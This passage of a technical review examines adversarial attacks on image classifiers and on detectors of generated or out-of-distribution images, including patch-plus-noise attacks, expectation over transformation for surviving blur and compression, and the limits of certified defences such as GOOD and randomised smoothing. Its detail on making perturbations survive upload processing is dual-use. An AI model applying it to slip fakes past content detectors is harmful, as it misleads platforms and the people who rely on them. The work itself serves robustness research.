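Mavali and colleagues emphasise that the diverse-input attack still reduced the average AUROC to 28.2% after high degradation, but the results for each collection in their appendix average 43.5%. The two sets of results agree for PGD and for UnivFD but differ for the other three detectors under most of the other attacks. Both averages show that the diverse-input attack still works after heavy processing. It lowered AUROC by 38 points more than degradation alone according to the first average, and by 23 points according to the second.

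The attacker in these tests also perturbed the real images to make them look generated. An attacker who only wanted the fakes accepted as real would lower the AUROC by less, as in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests of OOD detectors.

The diverse-input attack also reduced the AUROC of HIVE, a commercial detector, from 98.9% to 76.6% on 200 images without added degradation. HIVE's team confirmed the result.

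As a defence, Mavali and colleagues replaced UnivFD's CLIP network with a version trained to resist perturbations. Under the diverse-input attack, the stronger of two such versions had an AUROC of 72.2% without degradation (75.7% in the paper's text), 77.2% at the medium level and 74.5% at the high level. The defence lowered performance on clean images by 7 points. Because the attack was built on other detectors, these results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker with the new network's gradients.

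### Adversarial patches with noise

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image, like a sticker on an object, that an attacker can fill with any pattern while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) combined image noise with ten such patches from *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022). Each patch is designed to make a classifier choose one particular class, such as "banana" or "soap dispenser", and covers 50×50 pixels of a 224×224 image, or 5% of the area.

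The table shows results in percent for 5,000 ImageNet images, averaged over the patches. The noise severity was 2 out of 5. ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, while the two ResNets are convolutional.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch and Gaussian noise | Attack success, patch | Attack success, patch and Gaussian noise |
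|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 29.8 | 3.4 | 46.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 60.9 | 19.7 | 7.0 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7 | 83.7 | 67.0 | 0.7 | 8.9 |

Kumar and Agarwal built their dataset for testing patch detectors by adding noise to images that already had patches. They are less clear about the order in the classifier experiment, and at one point they refer to patches applied to noisy images. If the patch came first, it kept working after noise altered it. Its success would be less surprising if the noise came first, because the noise would have degraded only the patch's surroundings.

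They also didn't test noise without a patch, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy loss came from each. *ActMAD* (2022), a paper on adapting networks to corrupted images, reports an error rate of 63.6% for an unadapted ResNet-18 under Gaussian noise of the same severity, and *The Norm Must Go On* (2021) gives the same figure. Hendrycks and Dietterich report 30.2% for ResNet-18 on clean images. Noise alone therefore lowers accuracy from about 70% to 36%, leaving 52% of the correct answers. The patch alone left 39% in Kumar and Agarwal's test. If the two effects were independent, accuracy under both would be about 0.52 × 0.39 × 76.1%, or 15%. The measured 3.4% is much lower, though the comparison is rough because the image sets differ.

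The attack success rate gives stronger evidence. Pintor and colleagues count a success only when the classifier predicts the patch's target class, and Kumar and Agarwal's figures fit that definition. On ResNet-50, for example, the patch lowered accuracy by 22 points but had a success rate of 7%, so most of the new errors can't have counted as successes.

The noise must have made ResNet-18 more susceptible to the patches, because noise alone can't explain the 32.2-point rise in success rate, from 46.1% to 78.3%. The ten patches have ten different target classes, and the classifier gives each image one label, so even if it put every noisy image without a patch into one of those classes, the average rate per target would be only 10%. Of the 32.2 points, 26.4 correspond to the fall in correct answers and 5.8 to a fall in errors involving other classes.

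Kumar and Agarwal's results on object detectors, which find and name several objects in a picture, don't support the same conclusion. YOLO-v8's standard accuracy score fell from 36.7 to 33.4 with a patch and to 15.9 with both a patch and noise. This score isn't tied to a target class, so noise alone could have caused most of the second drop.

The transformers did much better than the convolutional networks, and Kumar and Agarwal attribute the difference to architecture. The comparison with ResNet-18 is unfair because Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches on ResNet-18 and two other convolutional networks, but no transformer. However, ResNet-50 wasn't one of those three networks, and it still did much worse than the transformers. Architecture may therefore matter, but training data may matter too, because in Pintor and colleagues' tests, two models trained on far more images lost only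 6 and 9 points of accuracy to the patches.

The transformers' advantage probably comes partly from resistance to the noise itself. In *ActMAD*, a ViT-B/16 was 46.9% accurate under Gaussian noise of the highest severity, while a ResNet-18 was 36.4% accurate at severity 2. An attacker with access to a transformer could optimise a patch against it, so the low success rates in the table don't establish that transformers are safe from patches.

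### Detecting the patches

Noise harmed the patch detectors much less than it harmed the classifiers. Each detector fed features from a pre-trained network into a simple classifier that separated patched images from clean ones. Kumar and Agarwal trained this simple classifier without noise, then added noise to both the patched and the clean test images.

| Detector and test | Dataset | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
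|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 features, known patch | COCO | 97.8 | 95.9 |
| VGG16 features, known patch | ImageNet | 97.9 | 94.9 |
| ViT features, new patches | COCO | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| ViT features, new patches | ImageNet | 76.9 | 71.3 |

COCO is a collection of images of everyday scenes, and VGG16 is an older convolutional network. All four rows use a simple classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent. For the new patches, Kumar and Agarwal trained the detector on one patch and tested it on the other nine, repeating this for each patch.

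The unfamiliar patch was a bigger problem than the noise. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect results on known patches can create a false sense of security. Accuracy combines false alarms with missed patches, so it doesn't show whether the detector began to flag noisy images that had no patch. Since the patches were made to fool classifiers, the detectors faced only a zero-knowledge attacker.

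Training with noise didn't clearly help. Kumar and Agarwal report that the best detector's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 79.81% when they trained it on noisy images, and they conclude that this kind of training doesn't improve robustness. But these figures closely match the detector's reported accuracy of 85% on test images without noise and 80% on test images with noise, so the drop may reflect the noisy test rather than the noisy training.

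### Erasing a perturbation or weakening its competition

The two studies differ in both the attack and the corruption. Mavali and colleagues' perturbations change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, often in fine patterns. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so it can cancel such patterns. For example, if a perturbation raises every other column of pixels by 8 levels and lowers the columns in between by 8, the 5×5 Gaussian blur in the high degradation level shrinks these changes to less than 0.2 levels.

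JPEG compression can have a similar effect. It divides an image into small blocks, expresses each block as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. This can erase faint patterns while changing strong ones very little. With a step of 40, for example, a strength of 15 becomes 0, while 310 becomes 320.

A patch has strong colours and covers a block of pixels. A 5×5 blur would mix 85% of the pixels in a 50×50 patch only with other pixels of the patch. It would remove fine detail inside the patch but leave its larger shapes.

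Noise adds further changes to an image rather than averaging the perturbation away, and those changes can hide the object as well as the attack. Suppose a classifier gives a patched photograph of a dog a score of 10 for "dog" and 8 for "banana", the patch's target. If noise lowers the dog score to 5 and the banana score to 7, the classifier now outputs "banana", even though the patch's effect has weakened. These numbers are invented, but this could plausibly explain the results on ResNet-18.

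An earlier experiment suggests that the type of corruption matters even when the attack stays the same. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacked YOLO with a perturbation that hid people from it. A 3×3 blur raised YOLO's average confidence on the attacked images by 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered it by less than 0.01 on unmodified ones. Random noise left confidence on the attacked images below 0.2, compared with about 0.9 or more on noisy images without the perturbation.

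The difference between Mavali and colleagues' results and Kumar and Agarwal's could therefore come from the type of corruption (blur and compression versus noise) as much as from the type of attack (faint perturbations versus visible patches). Separating the two explanations would require testing both attacks with both kinds of corruption on the same system, which neither study did.

### Preparing for later degradation

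An attacker who expects later processing can include it in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Instead of making one image fool the classifier, EOT maximises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big],$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $y_t$ the target class, and $t$ a change drawn at random from a set $T$, such as a rotation or added noise. The attacker also limits the average visible difference between $t(x')$ and $t(x)$, where $x$ is the original image. At each step, the program draws some changes, applies them, and averages the resulting gradients:

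$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'}\log P(y_t\mid t_i(x')).$$

Averaging the loss over corruptions favours patterns that work on both clean and corrupted images. Suppose a fine pattern lowers an attack's loss by 1.0 on a sharp image but has no effect after blur, while a coarse pattern with the same budget lowers it by 0.6 on either image. An ordinary attack produces the fine pattern. If half of the images will be blurred, the fine pattern lowers the loss by 0.5 on average and the coarse one by 0.6, so EOT produces the coarse pattern.

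Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet images so that a classifier would give each one a chosen wrong label even after random scaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. On average, 96.4% of the changed versions of each image got that label. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its shell, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various angles.

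Athalye and colleagues found that a perturbation generally had to be larger to survive a wider range of changes. In the invented example, the coarse pattern lowers the loss by only 0.6 on a sharp image, so the attacker needs a larger perturbation to match the fine pattern's effect there. If the range is too wide, no perturbation works. For example, none can survive a change that replaces every pixel value with a random one.

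EOT also takes more computation. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for testing attacks and defences, implements EOT by averaging gradients over a chosen number of random changes. Athalye and colleagues used 40 random changes per step for their 3D objects. At that rate, 40 steps of PGD would need 1,600 gradient computations instead of 40. An attacker can reduce the computation by drawing a single change per step, but the gradients are then noisier.

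The diverse-input attack randomly resizes the image during the search, which makes it a limited version of EOT. This probably explains why it survived medium degradation on UnivFD so much better than the ensemble attack. It also changed the images more visibly. Although both attacks had a budget of 8/255, its images had an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.871, compared with 0.921 for the ensemble attack.

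EOT can also make attacks more robust to transformations outside the chosen set, though it doesn't guarantee this. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) measured the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images that a classifier labels correctly again after a transformation. Perturbations optimised to survive Gaussian noise had lower destruction rates under other transformations too.

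Mavali and colleagues didn't optimise any attack for the full sequence of blur, shrinking, compression and noise. An attacker who did so might keep more of the attack's effect after high degradation, so their results don't give the worst case for an uploaded image. A stacked attack could prepare for an upload in the same way, by choosing a corruption $c$ and then a small perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

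$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J(t(c(x)+\delta))\big],$$

where $J$ is the loss for fooling the classifier and evading the detector, and $T$ contains the kinds of processing that the platform might apply. The corruption search would have to use this average too, because the corruption that works best before an upload may not work best after one.

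## What certificates say about stacked attacks

A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful image exists, because a better search might find one. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the decision on a given image, so no search of that set can succeed. Certificates exist for the small perturbations that PGD makes, but a stacked attack also corrupts the image, which can take it outside the certified set.

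### The gap between attacks and proofs

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) measures OOD detectors in three ways. The ordinary AUROC uses unaltered images. The adversarial AUROC uses unfamiliar images that an attack has altered to raise the classifier's confidence as far as it can. The guaranteed AUROC uses a proven upper limit on that confidence. The true worst case lies between the guaranteed and adversarial figures. The table gives all three in percent, with SVHN as the familiar data, CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

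| Detector | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, is Bitterwolf and colleagues' training method. A stronger attack could lower its AUROC by only about a further 0.3 points. This figure is approximate because the researchers attacked 1,000 images but computed the guarantee on the full test set. ACET did slightly better under attack, but its worst-case AUROC could be anywhere from 0% to 99.5%. Its guaranteed figure is 0% because this method of proof couldn't rule out harmful images, though they may not exist.

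Attacks on unfamiliar images are easy to get wrong. All the neurons in a layer can be inactive on such an image, which makes every gradient zero and leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran 500 steps from five starting points and also transferred perturbations from other models. Without the transferred perturbations, they would have greatly overestimated the robustness of some detectors. They warn that some of their adversarial AUROCs may still be too high.

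### How interval bounds limit confidence

GOOD relies on interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. At the input, every pixel value $x_i$ becomes the interval from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$. For a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, the upper bounds are

$$\overline z_{\text{new}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^+\overline z+W^-\underline z+b\big),$$

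where $\overline z$ and $\underline z$ are the previous layer's upper and lower bounds, $W^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Swapping $\overline z$ and $\underline z$ gives the lower bounds.

At the output, let $u_{kl}$ be the resulting upper bound on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$. The confidence anywhere in the epsilon ball is then at most

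$$\max_k\frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

Suppose an invented network receives two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.3, and the attack budget allows each to change by at most 0.1. The first hidden neuron computes $h_1=x_1-x_2$ and the second computes $h_2=x_1+x_2-0.5$. The first class's logit exceeds the second's by $2h_1-h_2$. Within the budget, the pixel values lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.2, 0.4], so $h_1$ lies in [0, 0.4] and $h_2$ in [0.1, 0.5]. The first logit can exceed the second by at most 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the second can exceed the first by at most 0.5. The confidence is therefore at most $1/(1+e^{-0.7})$, or 0.67. If the detector flags every image with a confidence below 0.75, no perturbation within the budget can get this image accepted.

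The bound is looser than it needs to be because it combines two values that can't occur together. The first neuron reaches 0.4 only when $x_1$ is 0.6, and the second falls to 0.1 only when $x_1$ is 0.4. The true logit difference never exceeds 0.5, which gives a confidence of at most 0.62. With a threshold of 0.65, every attack would fail, but the bound would be too loose to prove it.

This slack builds up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless in an ordinary network. GOOD therefore trains the network to keep the bounds small on a large collection of outliers. It raises the budget gradually because large bounds early in training can make the network give every class the same probability on every image.

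### What GOOD certifies and what it costs

Bitterwolf and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 0.03 for SVHN, and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, about a third of the usual 8/255. For one CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, they guaranteed that the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence stayed below 22.7% for every perturbation within that budget.

The guarantees depend heavily on how similar the unfamiliar images are to the familiar ones. With MNIST as the familiar data, the guaranteed AUROC was 78.0% for pictures of clothing but only 3.3% for handwritten letters. The AUROC for letters was 99.0% without an attack and 53.8% under attack, so the worst case could be anywhere from 3.3% to 53.8%.

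GOOD's worst-case training reduces ordinary detection performance on CIFAR-10. GOOD can apply this training to all the outliers in a batch or only to a chosen percentage with the lowest bounds. The table gives AUROCs in percent, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data.

| Detector | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
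| ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Applying the worst-case training to every outlier leaves almost no doubt about how robust the detector is, but the detector is barely better than chance in the worst case and much worse than Outlier Exposure when there is no attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the poor detection to the outliers, some of which still show CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. A network trained to have low confidence around an outlier image of a dog will also lose confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10.

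The GOOD paper emphasises that the method hardly affects classification accuracy, and the 80% version classifies 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 90.7% for Outlier Exposure. But this is little evidence of how much detection suffers. ACET may well be the more robust detector on CIFAR-10, since it did much better under a strong attack. Nobody has proved this, however, while users can rely on GOOD's lower figure because it is proven.

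*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reduces this cost by separating the two jobs. Its method, ProoD, trains a certified discriminator to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones and joins it to a classifier. A simple way to combine them is to use the classifier's probabilities in proportion to the chance $q$ that the image is familiar, and equal probabilities for all $K$ classes otherwise. The confidence can then never exceed

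$$q+\frac{1-q}{K}.$$

If the discriminator guarantees that $q$ is at most 5% throughout the ball, a ten-class system's confidence is at most 14.5%, whatever the classifier outputs, so the classifier no longer needs tight interval bounds of its own. The paper reports almost no loss in accuracy or ordinary OOD detection. The method also fixes the tendency of ReLU networks to become very confident on inputs far from the training data.

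### Certifying a list of corruptions

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes certified methods as giving assurances under specified conditions, whatever the attacker knows or can do. For GOOD, the condition is that the attacker stays within epsilon of the original image. In the earlier fog example, a certificate with a budget of 8/255 would cover only pixel values from 92 to 108, while PGD would search from 152 to 168. Certificates around clean images therefore wouldn't have ruled out ATOM's failure under the stacked attack on SVHN.

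A certificate around the original image covers a stacked attack if its radius is at least $r+\varepsilon$, where $r$ is the most the corruption changes any pixel value and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the gradient perturbation. A brightness change of 0.2 followed by PGD at 8/255 would need a radius of about 0.231. That is within GOOD's budget for MNIST but about 23 times its budget for CIFAR-10.

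For larger corruptions, the tester can repeat the proof around each corrupted image. Let $c_1,\dots,c_{76}$ be the 75 standard corruptions and "none". Suppose the detector's suspicion score $S$ satisfies

$$S(z)\ge\lambda\quad\text{for every } z\in B_\varepsilon(c_j(x)),\qquad j=1,\dots,76,$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold. Every image that a stacked attack can produce from this list lies in one of the 76 balls, so the detector flags all of them. It makes no difference whether the attacker chooses the corruption greedily or tries them all. The proof covers only the saved copies of the corrupted images, not new ones from the random programs.

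These proofs can take less computation than a thorough attack. Each layer needs about four matrix multiplications instead of one, so certifying 76 versions takes roughly as much computation as 304 forward passes. By the earlier estimate, running 40 steps of PGD from all 76 versions requires the equivalent of 9,120 forward passes.

The certification rates for individual corruptions don't determine how many images are certified against the whole stacked attack. Suppose a tester certifies 90 of 100 images in each of the 76 versions. If the same ten images fail every time, the other 90 are certified against the whole attack. But if images 1 to 10 fail in the first version, images 11 to 20 in the second and so on, every image fails in one of the first ten versions. The share certified in every version can therefore be anything from 0% to 90%.

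If 10% of images failed on each version and the failures were independent, the expected share of images certified on all 76 versions would be $0.9^{76}$, or about 0.03%. To guarantee a share of 90% without knowing how the failures overlap, the average failure rate per version would have to be at most 10%/76, or about 0.13%. A paper should therefore report the share of images certified on all versions as well as the average share certified per version.

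An adversarial-example detector needs a different proof, one showing that every image in the ball either keeps its correct label or is flagged. If the detector rightly accepts the clean photograph at the center, it doesn't flag the whole ball. The proof must then show either that the classifier is right throughout the ball, or that the ball can be divided into parts where it is right and parts where the detector flags every image.

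Training a classifier to be provably right throughout the ball lowers its accuracy on clean images. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for certified robustness at 2/255 that is only 71.2% accurate on clean images. GOOD avoids this loss of accuracy because it doesn't certify the labels of familiar images.

### Severities between the listed ones

A certificate for five levels of brightness doesn't cover an attacker who chooses a level between two of them. Suppose the attacker may add any number from −0.2 to 0.2 to all pixel values and then run PGD at 8/255. A grid of 41 brightness levels, spaced 0.01 apart, puts every possible level within 0.005 of a grid point. Certificates around those 41 images therefore cover the whole range if their radius is at least 8/255 + 0.005, or about 0.036.

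More generally, if a one-unit change in severity moves no pixel value by more than $L$, a grid with spacing $h$ needs certificates of radius

$$\varepsilon+\frac{Lh}{2}.$$

With only five brightness levels, the required radius in this example would be 0.081. A finer grid makes each proof easier but requires more of them, especially when corruptions have several settings. Covering every combination of Hsiung and colleagues' five colour and rotation changes, at 41 levels each, would require about 116 million proofs per image.

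The proof can instead treat the severity as another unknown. Suppose a neuron subtracts one pixel value from its neighbour. A brightness change adds the same amount to both and cancels out, so only PGD can affect the neuron, by at most 2 × 0.031, or about 0.06. An ordinary interval bound with a radius of 0.231 treats the two pixel values as independent and allows a change of 0.46. Tracking the shared brightness makes the bound over seven times tighter. This works as long as no values clip at black or white.

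Randomised smoothing gives another kind of certificate for continuous changes. The system adds random brightness and pixel noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the detector's decisions. Let $p$ be the probability that the detector flags a copy, and let $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_\delta$ be the standard deviations of the random brightness and pixel noise. If both are Gaussian and nothing clips, the majority vote still flags the image after any brightness change $b$ and perturbation $\delta$ for which

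$$\left(\frac{b}{\sigma_b}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma_\delta}\right)^2<\Phi^{-1}(p)^2,$$

provided $p$ is above one half. With standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.25, covering a brightness change of 0.2 and an L2 perturbation of 0.5 requires $p$ to be above about 98.7%. A tester has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

Smoothing works much better for L2 budgets than for the usual L-infinity ones. On CIFAR-10, the corners of the 8/255 ball are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from its center. Covering them with the same noise would require $p$ to be within about one part in a trillion of 100%, which no practical number of samples could establish. TSS, a method Li and colleagues published in 2021, extends smoothing to transformations such as blur and rotation, but it certifies classifiers rather than detectors.

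### A theorem about adversarial-example detection

*Provable Adversarial Detection* offers a different kind of guarantee. Its detector compares a classifier's inner features with a copy of the image whose pixel values are rounded to prime numbers. With two decimal places, 0.38 is treated as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit determines whether the result is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours in each representation, then uses the Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance to measure how differently the two groups are arranged. The idea is that an attack disturbs the two arrangements differently.

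The main theorem concerns the difference between this mismatch for a clean image and for its attacked version. With high probability,

$$|\mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{adv}}-\mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{clean}}|\ge\tau,\qquad \tau=\max\{L_{\text{adv}}-U_{\text{clean}},\,L_{\text{clean}}-U_{\text{adv}},\,0\},$$

where $L$ and $U$ are lower and upper bounds on the mismatch. If the bounds overlap, $\tau$ is zero and the theorem only states that an absolute value isn't negative. A further result limits the detector's error rate, but only when $\tau$ is positive.

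The paper argues that $\tau$ grows with the square of the perturbation's size. Its assumptions don't support this. They put an upper limit on how far a perturbation moves the features on average, whereas the argument needs a lower limit. The paper's explicit lower bound on the attacked image's mismatch is

$$2\theta(1-\theta)\big(\Delta-2(s+\ell)-D\big)_+^2.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the clean image's nearer and farther neighbours, and $\theta$ is the share of neighbours that are farther. The features can move by at most $s$, and $\ell$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. $D$ is the diameter of the neighbourhood among the rounded images, and the plus sign replaces a negative value with zero. If $\Delta$ is 5 and $D$ is 0.5, the bracket is 4.5 without a perturbation. It falls to 0.5 if an attack changes the label and $s$ is 1. The explicit bound therefore gets weaker as the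 perturbation gets larger.

The theorem also falls short of a certificate in other ways. Some of its bounds assume that the perturbation leaves the nearest neighbours unchanged. It allows low-probability exceptions, which an attacker would look for. It also covers only the local neighbourhoods, while the detector also uses distances to a fixed set of cluster centres. Against PGD, the detector's accuracy was 62.5% with local features alone and 97.8% with both kinds, so much of its performance comes from features that the theorem doesn't cover.

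The detector still caught 84% to 90% of attacks built with knowledge of everything except the secret bits. This is useful evidence, but the attack may have been weak because it was designed to keep the classifier's inner features close to those of the original image, which makes the label harder to change. An attacker could instead imitate a clean image of the target class, as Tramèr and colleagues did against another detector.

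For a stacked attack, the theorem has the same limitation as GOOD's certificate, because it starts from a clean image and allows only a small perturbation. Blur would be the obvious corruption to try first, because Gaussian blur, which the paper counts as an attack, was the hardest of 13 attacks to detect on CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 73% of the blurred images. The paper's explanation is that blur distorts both representations in similar ways, which reduces the mismatch. Adding PGD to a blurred image would test whether the reduced mismatch also hides a gradient attack. The paper's test of harmless corruptions gives results only for Gaussian noise, so it doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms on blurred photographs.
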